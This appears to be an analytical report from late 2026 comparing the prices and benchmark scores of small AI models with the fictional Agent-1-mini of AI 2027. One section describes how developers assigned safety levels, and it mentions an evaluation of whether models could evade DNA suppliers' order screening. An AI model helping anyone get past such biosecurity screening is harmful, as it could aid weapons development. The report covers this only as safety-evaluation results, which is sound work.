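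Haiku 4.5 was cheap for its ability but cost more than earlier Haiku models. Haiku 3.5 cost $0.80/$4, and the original Claude 3 Haiku cost $0.25/$1.25, a quarter of Haiku 4.5's price. In the blog post *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*, Willison (2025) wrote that he had hoped for a Claude model that competed on price with the cheapest from OpenAI and Google. He concluded that Anthropic was still focused on customers who want a model that is very good at code. Haiku 4.5 was the first Haiku that could reason before answering, which improves its answers but costs more because it uses more output tokens.

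The firm that wants 10,000 contracts summarized would use 20,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output for each. If every model used the same number of tokens, the firm would pay $900 with Sonnet 4.5, $450 with GPT-5, $300 with Haiku 4.5 and $90 with GPT-5 mini. Anthropic's small model cost two-thirds as much as OpenAI's flagship. A customer willing to change suppliers had little reason to see Haiku 4.5 as a dramatic price cut, though many customers also cared about speed or already had software built around Claude.

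Anthropic suggested having Sonnet 4.5 break a problem into steps and several copies of Haiku 4.5 carry them out in parallel. The small model does not need to be as good as the flagship if the flagship does the planning. This resembles the late-2026 chapter of AI 2027, in which people earn very well by managing teams of AIs, except that here another model does some of the managing.

### Why Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 under a lighter safety standard

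Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which require stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. Anthropic released Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3 and Haiku 4.5 under the less strict ASL-2, because it judged Haiku too weak in the most dangerous areas to need ASL-3.

Two kinds of ability could have put Haiku 4.5 in the higher category. One was substantially helping people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make biological or similar weapons. The other was independently doing a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic tests for the second ability with the hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified and sets the threshold at 50%. Haiku 4.5 solved 36.6% of them, almost exactly the same share as Sonnet 4.

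The biology results were more mixed. Haiku 4.5 scored clearly below Sonnet 4, an ASL-2 model, in three of five evaluations. In one long virology exercise it scored 0.76, above Sonnet 4's 0.60 but below Opus 4.1's 0.85. In a second virology exercise it scored only 0.17 to Sonnet 4's 0.58, and Anthropic took this as a sign that Haiku was not reliably good at the skills involved. The last evaluation tested whether models could evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Haiku did slightly better than earlier models on the only part they had not already mastered, but still did not pass it reliably. Anthropic concluded from these results together that Haiku did not need ASL-3.

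This testing was lighter than Anthropic's testing of its flagship models. Anthropic used only automated tests, with no trials involving human participants or sessions in which experts try to draw out dangerous information. It also skipped the tests that government partners had run on earlier models before their release, because it did not consider Haiku 4.5 a frontier model. It partly made up for this by also testing versions trained only to be helpful, without the usual refusals, and reporting the scores of whichever version did best.

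The lighter standard made sense for Haiku 4.5 because the model matched Sonnet 4 in coding without approaching the flagship in biology. A small model as capable as Agent-1-mini may not lag behind its flagship in this way. If it came close in every field, the same policy would require the flagship's safeguards, and the developer would have to pay for testing and running them while charging much less for the model.

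### Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash

Google released two Flash models in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash came out as a preview in the spring and as a stable version on 17 June, priced at $0.30/$2.50. Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick (2025) explained in *Gemini 2.5* that the input price had doubled from the preview's $0.15, while the output price for answers with reasoning had fallen from $3.50. The preview's separate rates for answers with and without reasoning had confused developers. The flagship, Gemini 2.5 Pro, cost $1.25/$10 for requests of up to 200,000 tokens, about four times as much as 2.5 Flash.

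Gemini 3 Flash followed on 17 December 2025 at $0.50/$3. It replaced 2.5 Flash as the default model in the Gemini app, where it was free for everyone, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Flash*. Google also began making it the default worldwide in AI Mode, the chatbot-like version of its search engine. It therefore had perhaps the widest free access of the four small models, and users didn't have to use up an allowance of a better model before getting it.

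Google DeepMind's *Hands-on with Gemini 2.5* gives scores for the two 2.5 models. The table below compares them with those Google published for Gemini 3 Flash, including a mathematics score that appears in The Decoder's *Google makes Gemini 3 Flash the default for search*. All three models reasoned before answering.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price | $0.30/$2.50 | $1.25/$10 | $0.50/$3 |
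| SWE-bench Verified | 48.9% | 59.6% | 78% |
| AIME 2025 | 72.0% | 88.0% | 95.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | 82.8% | 86.4% | 90.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0% | 21.6% | 33.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was close to Google's flagship model in science but far behind in software repair and mathematics. It got half as many questions right on Humanity's Last Exam and on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, where it scored 26.9% to the flagship's 54.0%. This fits the pattern among the Qwen3 models, where the smaller ones fell furthest behind on specialist questions.

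Six months later, Gemini 3 Flash beat 2.5 Pro on every test in the table, at 40% of its input price and 30% of its output price. Google said it also ran three times as fast and used 30% fewer tokens on everyday tasks. If that reduction applies to output tokens, the output for an average task cost about a fifth of what it did with 2.5 Pro.

Gemini 3 Flash also came close to Google's flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, which had been released a month earlier at $2/$12. Google reported that Flash beat Pro on SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI also had Flash ahead in its own figures, at 75% to 73%. Pro led in graduate-level science, at 93% to 89%, and scored 153 on Epoch's overall index, compared with 152 for Flash. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's flagship from November 2025, also scored 152.

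Kilpatrick (2025), in *Build with Gemini 3 Flash, frontier intelligence that scales with you*, put Gemini 3 Flash's price at less than a quarter of 3 Pro's. It was exactly a quarter for requests of up to 200,000 tokens and less than that for longer ones, because Google charged extra for long requests with Pro but not with Flash.

Google has disclosed little about how it got so much of the flagship's ability into a cheaper model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) describes Flash as "based on Gemini 3 Pro" and refers readers to Pro's documentation for its architecture and training data. That description is consistent with distillation but does not prove that Google used it.

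The same document describes Flash as less capable than Pro, and Google used this to justify a shortcut in safety testing. It had found that Pro did not reach any of the critical levels of dangerous ability in its safety framework, so it cleared Flash based on Pro's results. This reasoning is sound if Flash is weaker in every dangerous area. However, Google also advertised that Flash beat Pro at agentic coding, a skill that matters for hacking. Since Pro had not reached the critical levels, the inconsistency probably made no practical difference in this case.

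Like Haiku, Flash became more expensive from one version to the next. Its input price rose by two-thirds between the two stable versions, and its output price rose by a fifth. OpenAI later set the input price of GPT-5.4 mini at $0.75, three times that of GPT-5 mini. These companies made a given level of ability cheaper but charged more for newer versions of their small models. Customers got the full benefit of falling prices only by moving down a tier, for instance from 2.5 Pro to 3 Flash.

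### How the four models compare with Agent-1-mini

The table compares each small model with its same-day flagship and then with older models, using the checklist's price and ability tests. A model passes on price if its list price is a tenth or less of the other model's. The table shows SWE-bench Verified scores because every company reported them, but the ability verdicts also take the other tests into account.

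| Small model | Compared with | Times cheaper (input/output) | SWE-bench Verified | Price test | Ability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro (same day) | 4.2 / 4 | 48.9% against 59.6% | Fail | Fail |
| GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 (same day) | 5 / 5 | 71.0% against 74.9% | Fail | Partial |
| GPT-5 mini | o3 (older) | 8 / 4, or 40 / 20 at o3's launch price | 71.0% against 69.1% | Depends on date | Pass |
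| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 (same day) | 3 / 3 | 73.3% against 77.2% | Fail | Partial |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4 (older) | 3 / 3 | 73.3% against 72.7% | Fail | Pass, except in hacking |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 (older) | 15 / 15 | 73.3% against 74.5% | Pass | Partial |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro (same day) | 4 / 4 | 75% against 73% (Epoch AI) | Fail | Pass |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro (older) | 2.5 / 3.3 | 78% against 59.6% | Fail | Pass |

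Gemini 2.5 Flash has only one row because Google's table compares it with other 2.5 models and not with an earlier flagship.

Every model failed the price test against its same-day flagship, partly because the flagships were themselves inexpensive. GPT-5's input price was a twelfth of Opus 4.1's, so a small model ten times cheaper than GPT-5 would have cost about $0.13/$1. OpenAI and Google sold models at such prices, but those models were much weaker. GPT-5 nano cost a twenty-fifth as much as GPT-5 and failed almost two-thirds of the customer service tasks that GPT-5 nearly always completed. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, at $0.10/$0.40, was at least twelve times cheaper than 2.5 Pro and completed about half as many software repair tasks.

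How GPT-5 mini compares with o3 on price depends on which o3 price one uses. OpenAI launched o3 in April 2025 at $10/$40 and cut this to $2/$8 in June. Mini cost at most one-twentieth of the launch price, but most of that difference came from the June cut. A developer who switched from o3 to mini in early August saved seven-eighths of the price on input and three-quarters on output.

Haiku 4.5 best fits the description of a tenfold price cut, but only when compared with Opus 4.1, which Anthropic had released in August at $15/$75. Haiku cost a fifteenth as much and scored about one point lower on SWE-bench Verified. Much of that price drop had come two weeks earlier with Sonnet 4.5, then Anthropic's best coding model, which sold for a fifth of Opus 4.1's price. Haiku cost a third as much as Sonnet. Its virology scores suggest that it matched Opus 4.1 more closely in coding than in scientific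 knowledge.

Gemini 3 Flash is the closest match to the more impressive reading of AI 2027, in which the small model is nearly as capable as the flagship sold on the same day. It passed the ability test against both baselines, but its price was a quarter of the flagship's rather than a tenth. It also gave Google no clear lead over its rivals, since OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six days earlier, scored 157 on Epoch's index to Flash's 152.

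## How close are the small models of 2026?

Between June and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each cut the price of their small models by about 90%. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 now cost far less than a tenth as much as their companies' flagships, a wider price gap than *AI 2027* gave Agent-1-mini. They are also much less capable than the flagships, especially on long tasks. Two other OpenAI models came closer to *AI 2027*'s overall description of Agent-1-mini: GPT-5.6 Luna, for about a month from the end of July, and GPT-6.1 Sol, a mid-priced model from late September.

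### The price war of July to October

Until the summer, new small models usually cost more than the ones they replaced. OpenAI had tripled the input price of its mini models between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. On 26 June it announced GPT-5.6 in three sizes: the flagship Sol at $5/$30, the middle model Terra at $2.50/$15 and the small model Luna at $1/$6 (Willison, 2026). Luna cost a fifth as much as Sol, the same ratio as between GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 the year before. Anthropic was still selling Haiku 4.5 at $1/$5. Willison pointed out a month later that Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was cheaper than both, at $0.25/$1.50.

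On 30 July, three weeks after GPT-5.6 went on sale, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, to $0.20/$1.20. It cut Terra's price by 20% and left Sol's unchanged. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that companies often wait months before cutting a new model's price, and mentions growing pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic from cheaper Chinese open-weight models.

The next price cuts came on 22 September. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 at $4/$20, a fifth less than each of the previous five Opus models. About an hour later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol at $2/$10 and GPT-6 Luna at $0.10/$0.50. OpenAI had introduced a new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, at $10/$50 earlier that month, so Sol was now the name of its mid-priced model. Willison (2026) found that only two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5 nano, had ever been cheaper than GPT-6 Luna, and both were far weaker.

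Haiku 4.5 now cost ten times as much as its OpenAI counterpart. On 7 October Anthropic replaced it with Haiku 5.5, which costs the same as GPT-6 Luna for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens.

| Date | Model | List price |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Luna, as announced | $1/$6 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna, after the cut | $0.20/$1.20 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10/$0.50 |
| 7 October | Claude Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | $0.10/$0.50 |
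| 7 October | Claude Haiku 5.5, longer prompts | $0.50/$2.50 |

If every model used the same number of tokens, summarizing the firm's 10,000 contracts would cost $30 with either GPT-6 Luna or Haiku 5.5. In 2025, it would have cost $90 with GPT-5 mini and $300 with Haiku 4.5. GPT-6 Astra launched at the same price as the hypothetical flagship in the original example, so it would do the job for $3,000.

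The two small models differ more in price on long documents. Luna's price also rises, but only above 272,000 tokens and only to $0.20/$0.75 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*). A prompt of 150,000 tokens costs 7.5 cents with Haiku and 1.5 cents with Luna. Most customers will rarely pay Haiku's higher rate, because about 90% of requests to the earlier Haiku were under the limit, according to *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Cutting The Cost Of Its Smallest Model* (Kanchwala, 2026). Haiku 5.5 also splits the same text into more tokens than Haiku 4.5, so the real saving is smaller than the list prices suggest.

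Some prices in this price war were temporary. OpenAI described its GPT-5.6 rates as promotional and scheduled a 25% increase for November, but it told Franzen that the GPT-6 prices are permanent.

Ordinary customers can use both models. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists the model as available to free users of the Claude app and to developers through Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. At launch, free users could use OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna only in the desktop app, and nobody could select it in ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

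In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at $8/$40 and GPT-6.2 Sol, still at $2/$10, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The release did not include a new Luna. Artificial Analysis is a benchmarking firm whose Intelligence Index combines results from several tests into one score. The same month, the firm tested Muse Ember, a new cheap model from Meta, and found that it equalled Haiku 5.5 on the index at a third of the cost per task.

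### Google's Flash becomes a mid-priced model

Google, by contrast, kept raising the price of Flash, which had already gone from $0.30/$2.50 to $0.50/$3 in the second half of 2025. Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash cost $0.75/$3.75, and Google will double this to $1.50/$7.50 on 1 January 2027, according to a price list that Franzen compiled. Input will then cost five times as much as it did for the newest Flash in mid-2025, and output three times as much. The input price will also be higher than that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's flagship in mid-2025.

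The models have also become much more capable. On 20 August, AnotherWrapper's *Artificial Analysis Index* (2026), a third-party tracker of the Intelligence Index, listed Gemini 3.7 Flash at 56. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59, while its middle model, Terra, scored 55 and its small one, Luna, scored 51. Google has in effect moved the Flash name up a tier, leaving Flash-Lite at the bottom of its range.

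At its temporary price, 3.7 Flash cost about a seventh as much as OpenAI's flagship for input and an eighth as much for output, and it scored only three points lower. This is fairly close to what AI 2027 describes, except that the scenario's cheap model and flagship come from the same company. The January increase will halve Flash's price advantage. It will then cost three-quarters as much as GPT-6 Sol and fifteen times as much as GPT-6 Luna.

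### What Haiku 5.5 can do

Anthropic published results for Haiku 5.5 alongside those for its predecessor, for GPT-6 Luna, and for Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's mid-priced model. The table shows most of these results, as reported in Rijo's *Anthropic Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than 4.5* (2026).

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2.1 (professional work, as a rating) | 735 | 1620 | 1437 | 1840 |
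| OSWorld 2.1, offline subset (operating a computer) | 15.7% | 72.4% | 48.9% | 83.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (long command-line tasks) | 0.0% | 39.2% | 16.4% | 70.6% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 (changes to real software) | – | 46.4% | 42.4% | 52.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 10.2% | 45.9% | – | 56.9% |
| Chartography (visual reasoning) | 6.4% | 46.4% | 29.1% | 61.6% |

Haiku 5.5 beat GPT-6 Luna on every test for which Anthropic gave both scores, as Gangwar (2026) also noted in *Claude Haiku 5.5 is here*. Anthropic chose the tests, but most of the margins are too wide for that to explain them. The exception is FrontierCode, where the models are four points apart.

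Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* tests models on real-world work tasks, with access to the web and a command line. A rotating panel of leading AI models judges the results. The scores are Elo ratings, in which only the difference between two ratings matters. On the usual Elo scale, a model that is d points ahead should win 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of comparisons. Haiku 5.5 is 220 points behind Sonnet 5.5, so the judges should prefer Sonnet's work about 78% of the time. Haiku is 183 points ahead of Luna and should win about 74% of those comparisons.

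In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) reset the scale so that human performance is 1000. Haiku 4.5 scores well below that level and Haiku 5.5 scores 620 points above it, which implies that the judges would prefer Haiku 5.5's work to a person's 97% of the time. That figure calls for some caution because the judges are AI models, which may favor qualities that other AI models are good at producing, and because a job involves more than a series of separate tasks. Still, the improvement from Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5 was very large for one year, and it came with a tenfold price cut.

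OSWorld 2.1 measures how well a model can operate a real computer to finish long tasks with many steps. Haiku 5.5 scores 72.4% on it. AI 2027 predicted that Agent-1 would score 80% on the original OSWorld, which is much easier. Haiku 4.5 scored 50.7% on the original and only 15.7% on 2.1. Haiku 5.5 would therefore very probably beat 80% on the original. On everyday computer tasks, a model that costs $0.10/$0.50 seems to have reached the level AI 2027 predicted for the flagship Agent-1.

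### Why long tasks are still hard for it

Haiku 5.5 completes 39.2% of the complex professional tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, little more than half of Sonnet 5.5's 70.6%. It comes closer on FrontierCode, where the model changes existing software, and gets almost nine-tenths of Sonnet's score.

Two models can look almost equal on short tasks and very different on long ones, because small differences in reliability add up. Suppose every task takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins the result. A model that finishes 39.2% of such tasks gets each step right 98.1% of the time, and one that finishes 70.6% gets each step right 99.3% of the time. On a task with only five steps, the same two models would succeed 91% and 97% of the time. This is only an illustration, since real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes.

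A low price can make up for some of this, because a customer can afford to run a cheap model several times. If Haiku's failures were independent, at least one of three attempts would succeed on about 78% of the tasks, more than Sonnet completes in one attempt. In practice the figure would be lower, because Haiku fails some tasks however often it tries. The customer also needs a dependable way to tell which attempt worked. Software often comes with automatic tests for this, but a market analysis or a legal memo does not.

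Anthropic recommends Haiku 5.5 for focused edits, form filling, summaries and sorting requests, and Opus 5.5 for complex coding and knowledge work. As with Haiku 4.5, it suggests letting a stronger model do the planning. Haiku 5.5's recommended role is quite close to AI 2027's description of Agent-1, the story's flagship, which fails at tasks with many steps and needs careful management. Haiku's weakness on Terminal-Bench therefore fits Agent-1 fairly well, though it sets Haiku apart from the real flagships of 2026.

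Artificial Analysis (2026) independently tested Haiku 5.5 on a new version of its Intelligence Index, introduced in October. The index gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general questions. At maximum reasoning effort, Haiku 5.5 scored 36 and Opus 5.5 scored 58. Haiku 5.5 completed 20% of a set of long scientific research tasks, compared with 59% for Opus 5.5 and 63% for GPT-6 Astra.

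Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the index at its lowest reasoning effort, almost the same as Haiku at its highest. Turning Opus down from maximum to low effort reduced its cost per task from $10.04 to $0.98 and its score by 23 points. So Anthropic's customers could already cut their costs tenfold without changing models, if they accepted the lower score.

### What Luna can do

When OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna in July, it wrote that the model performed about as well as the leading models of a year earlier, at roughly 6% of the cost per task and nearly nine times the speed. It also reported that Luna beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, while costing almost 99% less per task.

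The second claim depends heavily on the choice of test. Fable 5 was the top model on the Intelligence Index that month. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) put GPT-5.6 Sol one point behind it at 59 and Luna at 51. Luna was therefore clearly weaker than Fable 5 across a wide range of tasks, but it was very good for its price. Even before OpenAI cut that price by 80%, Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) found that either Luna or Sol was better than Terra for the same money, or as good for less, at every setting, so customers had no reason to buy Terra.

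OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Luna, at higher reasoning effort, matches the factual accuracy of GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship until September, at about a hundredth of the cost. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* reports that the company measured this with an internal test built from de-identified real conversations in which users had pointed out a mistake.

The list prices explain only part of the hundredfold saving. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $4/$20 by then, forty times as much as GPT-6 Luna, so Luna must also have used fewer tokens or taken more of its input from the cache. The test usefully covers mistakes that real users noticed, but it leaves out any they missed, which may be more harmful. It also measures whether answers are correct, and a model can answer correctly without being able to finish a long project. GPT-6 Luna completed only 16.4% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench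 4.0.

Independent measurements on launch day were less favorable. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Sol and Luna* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Luna scored two points lower than GPT-5.6 Luna on Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index. GPT-6 Sol scored 48 on the Intelligence Index, one point more than GPT-5.6 Sol. Digital Matters concluded that the launch was really a price cut. The two-point decline is small and on a single coding index, and OpenAI reported improvements on other tests, so GPT-6 Luna may well be better than its predecessor at some kinds of work. But customers who switched in September mainly got similar ability at half the price.

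### The price test

Artificial Analysis often changes its Intelligence Index, so scores are comparable only within one version. GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell from 51 in July to 38 in September because the tests had become harder. Each row of the table below therefore uses two scores from the same version. Cost per task is the average token bill at the highest reasoning effort and does not include human checking.

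| Model | Compared with | List price, times cheaper | Cost per task, times cheaper | Index scores | Price test | Ability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, after the cut | GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 11 | 38 and 47 | Pass | Partial |
| GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra | 100 | – | – | Pass | Fail |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 40 | – | 36 and 58 | Pass | Fail |
| GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 3 | 48 and 53 | Fail | Partial |
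| GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 4.5 | 52 and 53 | Fail | Pass |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 | 5 | 11 | 52 and 53 | Pass per task only | Pass |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 58 and 53 | Fail | Pass |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | 5 | about 7 | 57 and 57 | Fail | Pass |

GPT-6 Luna and Haiku 5.5 fail the ability test by a wide margin. Luna has no index score in the table, but its predecessor was 15 points behind Astra, OpenAI's flagship, and the coding results give little reason to think the gap has closed. Franzen reports that OpenAI recommends Luna for summarizing, extracting information and answering simple questions. Since OpenAI lowered Astra's price in November, Luna has cost an eightieth as much as Astra, up from a hundredth.

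Both models do much better against the flagships of 2025. Haiku 5.5 scored 45.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 24.8% for GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-5 cost more than twelve times as much for input and twenty times as much for output. This comparison technically meets AI 2027's prediction, but GPT-5 is more than a year old and its maker would no longer recommend it. In AI 2027's story, Agent-1 is still the best model on sale when Agent-1-mini comes out.

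GPT-5.6 Luna is the small model that comes closest to meeting both tests against a current flagship. After 30 July it cost a twenty-fifth as much per token as Sol, but it used more tokens, so it cost about an eleventh as much per task ($0.18 compared with $1.99, according to Artificial Analysis). That is almost exactly AI 2027's ratio. Luna scored eight points below Sol on the July version of the index and nine points below on the September version, so it was a good deal weaker but in the same general class. The match lasted only until early September, when Astra replaced Sol as the flagship and the gap grew to 15 points.

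Mid-priced models have the opposite problem. They nearly match the flagships in ability, but the price difference is too small. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol scored one point less than GPT-6 Astra and cost $0.72 per task to Astra's $3.26. The saving was larger in coding, where GPT-6.1 Sol at its second-highest reasoning effort scored a point more than Astra on the Coding Agent Index for less than 15% of the cost per task. In November, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra on the whole Intelligence Index for about a seventh of the cost. By then OpenAI's flagship was GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored five points more than GPT-6.2 Sol and cost four times as much per token.

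The best mid-priced match pairs models from two companies. In early September, Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's most expensive model, tied with GPT-6 Astra at the top of the index. It cost $7.63 per task. A few weeks later, GPT-6.1 Sol scored within a point of Fable 5.1 for less than a tenth of the price. A customer who switched from Fable 5.1 to GPT-6.1 Sol got almost exactly the deal that AI 2027 describes, but from a competitor of Anthropic.

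Opus 5.5 is a weaker candidate. An Anthropic employee, in a post that Willison quotes, said it had "the intelligence of Fable 5.1", and it scored higher than Fable 5.1 on the Intelligence Index. Its list price is two-fifths of Fable 5.1's. At maximum effort, though, Opus 5.5 reasons at such length that it cost $10.04 per task in October, only 23% less than Fable 5.1. In an extreme case, when Willison asked it to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, it twice used its entire limit of 128,000 output tokens on reasoning and returned no drawing, costing him $2.56 each time.

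No model of 2026 combines all the properties of Agent-1-mini. The small models are cheap enough, but it takes a mid-priced model to be good enough. GPT-5.6 Luna came closest to being both cheap and good enough, about two months before the scenario's date of late 2026.

### Did a cheap model put any company ahead?

In AI 2027, Agent-1-mini restores OpenBrain's lead just as its rivals are catching up. OpenAI is the obvious company to compare with OpenBrain, because it started the price war and made the largest cuts. Its advantage in small models was short. For ten weeks after the July cut, Anthropic had nothing close to GPT-5.6 Luna's price. When OpenAI halved the price again with GPT-6 Luna, Anthropic matched it in 15 days with a model that did better on the published tests. About a month after that, Meta's Muse Ember equalled Haiku 5.5 at a third of the cost per task. Even Luna's list price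 was not the lowest on the day it appeared, because Meta already sold a version of Muse Spark at $0.10/$0.20.

These gaps are much shorter than those in the scenario, which puts OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind. Anthropic can hardly have developed Haiku 5.5 in the 15 days after GPT-6 Luna came out. It had announced on 22 September that the model was coming, and probably had only the price left to decide. Two companies working on similar products at the same time can respond to each other's price cuts almost immediately if they are willing to accept lower margins.

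Companies changed places at the top of the market by releasing better flagships, not small models. Fable 5 was one point ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra drew level with Fable 5.1 in September. Opus 5.5 led Astra by one point in October. In November Claude Fable 5.2 took first place, with GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon two points behind Astra.

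OpenAI has a stronger claim to lead in value for money, mainly because of its mid-priced model, GPT-6.1 Sol. When that model came out at the end of September, no cheaper model matched it at any of its effort settings. In October it scored within four points of Opus 5.5 at about an eighth of the cost per task. Anthropic's mid-priced model, Sonnet 5.5, scored slightly higher than GPT-6.1 Sol in September but used more output tokens per task than any other model Artificial Analysis had measured. By mid-November, OpenAI's models were the cheapest way to reach most levels of ability on the index, and Anthropic's and Meta's were the cheapest at the rest. OpenAI's advantage had then lasted seven weeks, longer than GPT-6 Luna's, but Anthropic ranked first in ability in both October and November.

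## Do open-weight models fit the description better?

*AI 2027* describes Agent-1-mini as "more easily fine-tuned" than the flagship. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it without asking its maker, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic decide what customers may do with GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. The best open-weight models of late 2026 are also very cheap, and one of them, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro, is closer in ability to the leading flagship than GPT-5.6 Luna was. However, nothing in *AI 2027* suggests that OpenBrain publishes Agent-1-mini's weights. OpenBrain is also the leading company in the story, while the makers of these open-weight models are trying to catch up.

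The current models follow a pattern that the Chinese company DeepSeek set in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek published R1's weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell the model. R1 had 671 billion parameters, too many for most customers to run, so DeepSeek also released six distilled versions with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. It made them by training open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1's help.

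### DeepSeek V4.1 Flash

DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash on 10 September 2026 and published the weights under the MIT licence, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*. DeepSeek (2026) explains that the model has 552 billion parameters but uses only eight billion for each token it reads and 16 billion for each it writes. This suits AI agents, which read much more than they write. The list price is $0.15/$0.60 off-peak and twice that at peak hours, which are on weekday mornings in Greenwich time.

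DeepSeek's own test results appear in AMAImedia's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-FP8-GGUF*, the page for a converted copy of the model that a dubbing-software company has put online.

| Test | V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek V4-Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 74.2% | 62.7% | 73.0% | 74.0% |
| Agents' Last Exam (professional work) | 31.8% | 25.7% | 26.7% | 28.6% |
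| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (long command-line tasks) | 31.2% | 12.4% | 39.9% | 51.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90.9% | 92.4% | 94.1% | 93.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 36.8% | 42.7% (text questions only) | 44.5% | 56.3% |

V4.1 Flash matches the two American models in software engineering, but that result depends on the program that connects the model to the code. DeepSeek got 74.2% with a minimal program, while the same model scored 69.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 65.6% in OpenAI's Codex, which many developers use every day. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, it scores well above GPT-6 Luna but below Haiku 5.5.

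V4-Pro was DeepSeek's flagship until V4.1 Flash replaced it. From 14 September, DeepSeek sent all V4-Pro requests to V4.1 Flash and charged V4.1 Flash's lower price. V4-Pro had cost 4.4 times as much for input and 3.3 times as much for output. V4.1 Flash is better at agentic work but has less factual knowledge. Before the last phase of training, it answered 42.3% of a set of short factual questions correctly, while V4-Pro, which has almost three times as many parameters, answered 55.2%.

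### Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6

Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and electric cars, released MiMo V2.6 Pro and MiMo V2.6 Flash on 21 September. The weights of both are on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, in Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* collection. *Better than DeepSeek* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Pro has an MIT licence and costs $0.435/$0.87, while Flash costs $0.14/$0.28. Xiaomi also used the MIT licence for both models of the previous generation and said customers could fine-tune them without further authorization.

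The blogger 17802032796 (2026) reports in *小米 MiMo V2.6-Flash 升級解析* that Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6-Flash has 309 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active, and scores about 38 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. That is level with GPT-5.6 Luna and one point below V4.1 Flash. Pro scored 46, the highest of any open-weight model at the time and five points more than Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

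MiMo Pro is also unusually cheap to use. Artificial Analysis measured its cost at $0.13 per task, compared with $0.18 for GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored eight points lower. xAI's Grok 4.7 came out on the same day as Pro and got the same score, but cost $3.74 per task, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *罗福莉带小米登顶全球开源榜首！大规模RL立功，斩杀Grok 4.7* (2026).

The table applies the checklist's price and ability tests, using DeepSeek's off-peak price.

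| Model | Compared with | List price, times cheaper (input/output) | Index scores | Price test | Ability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-6 Astra | 67 / 83 | 39 and 53 | Pass | Fail |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4.4 / 3.3 | – | Fail | Pass |
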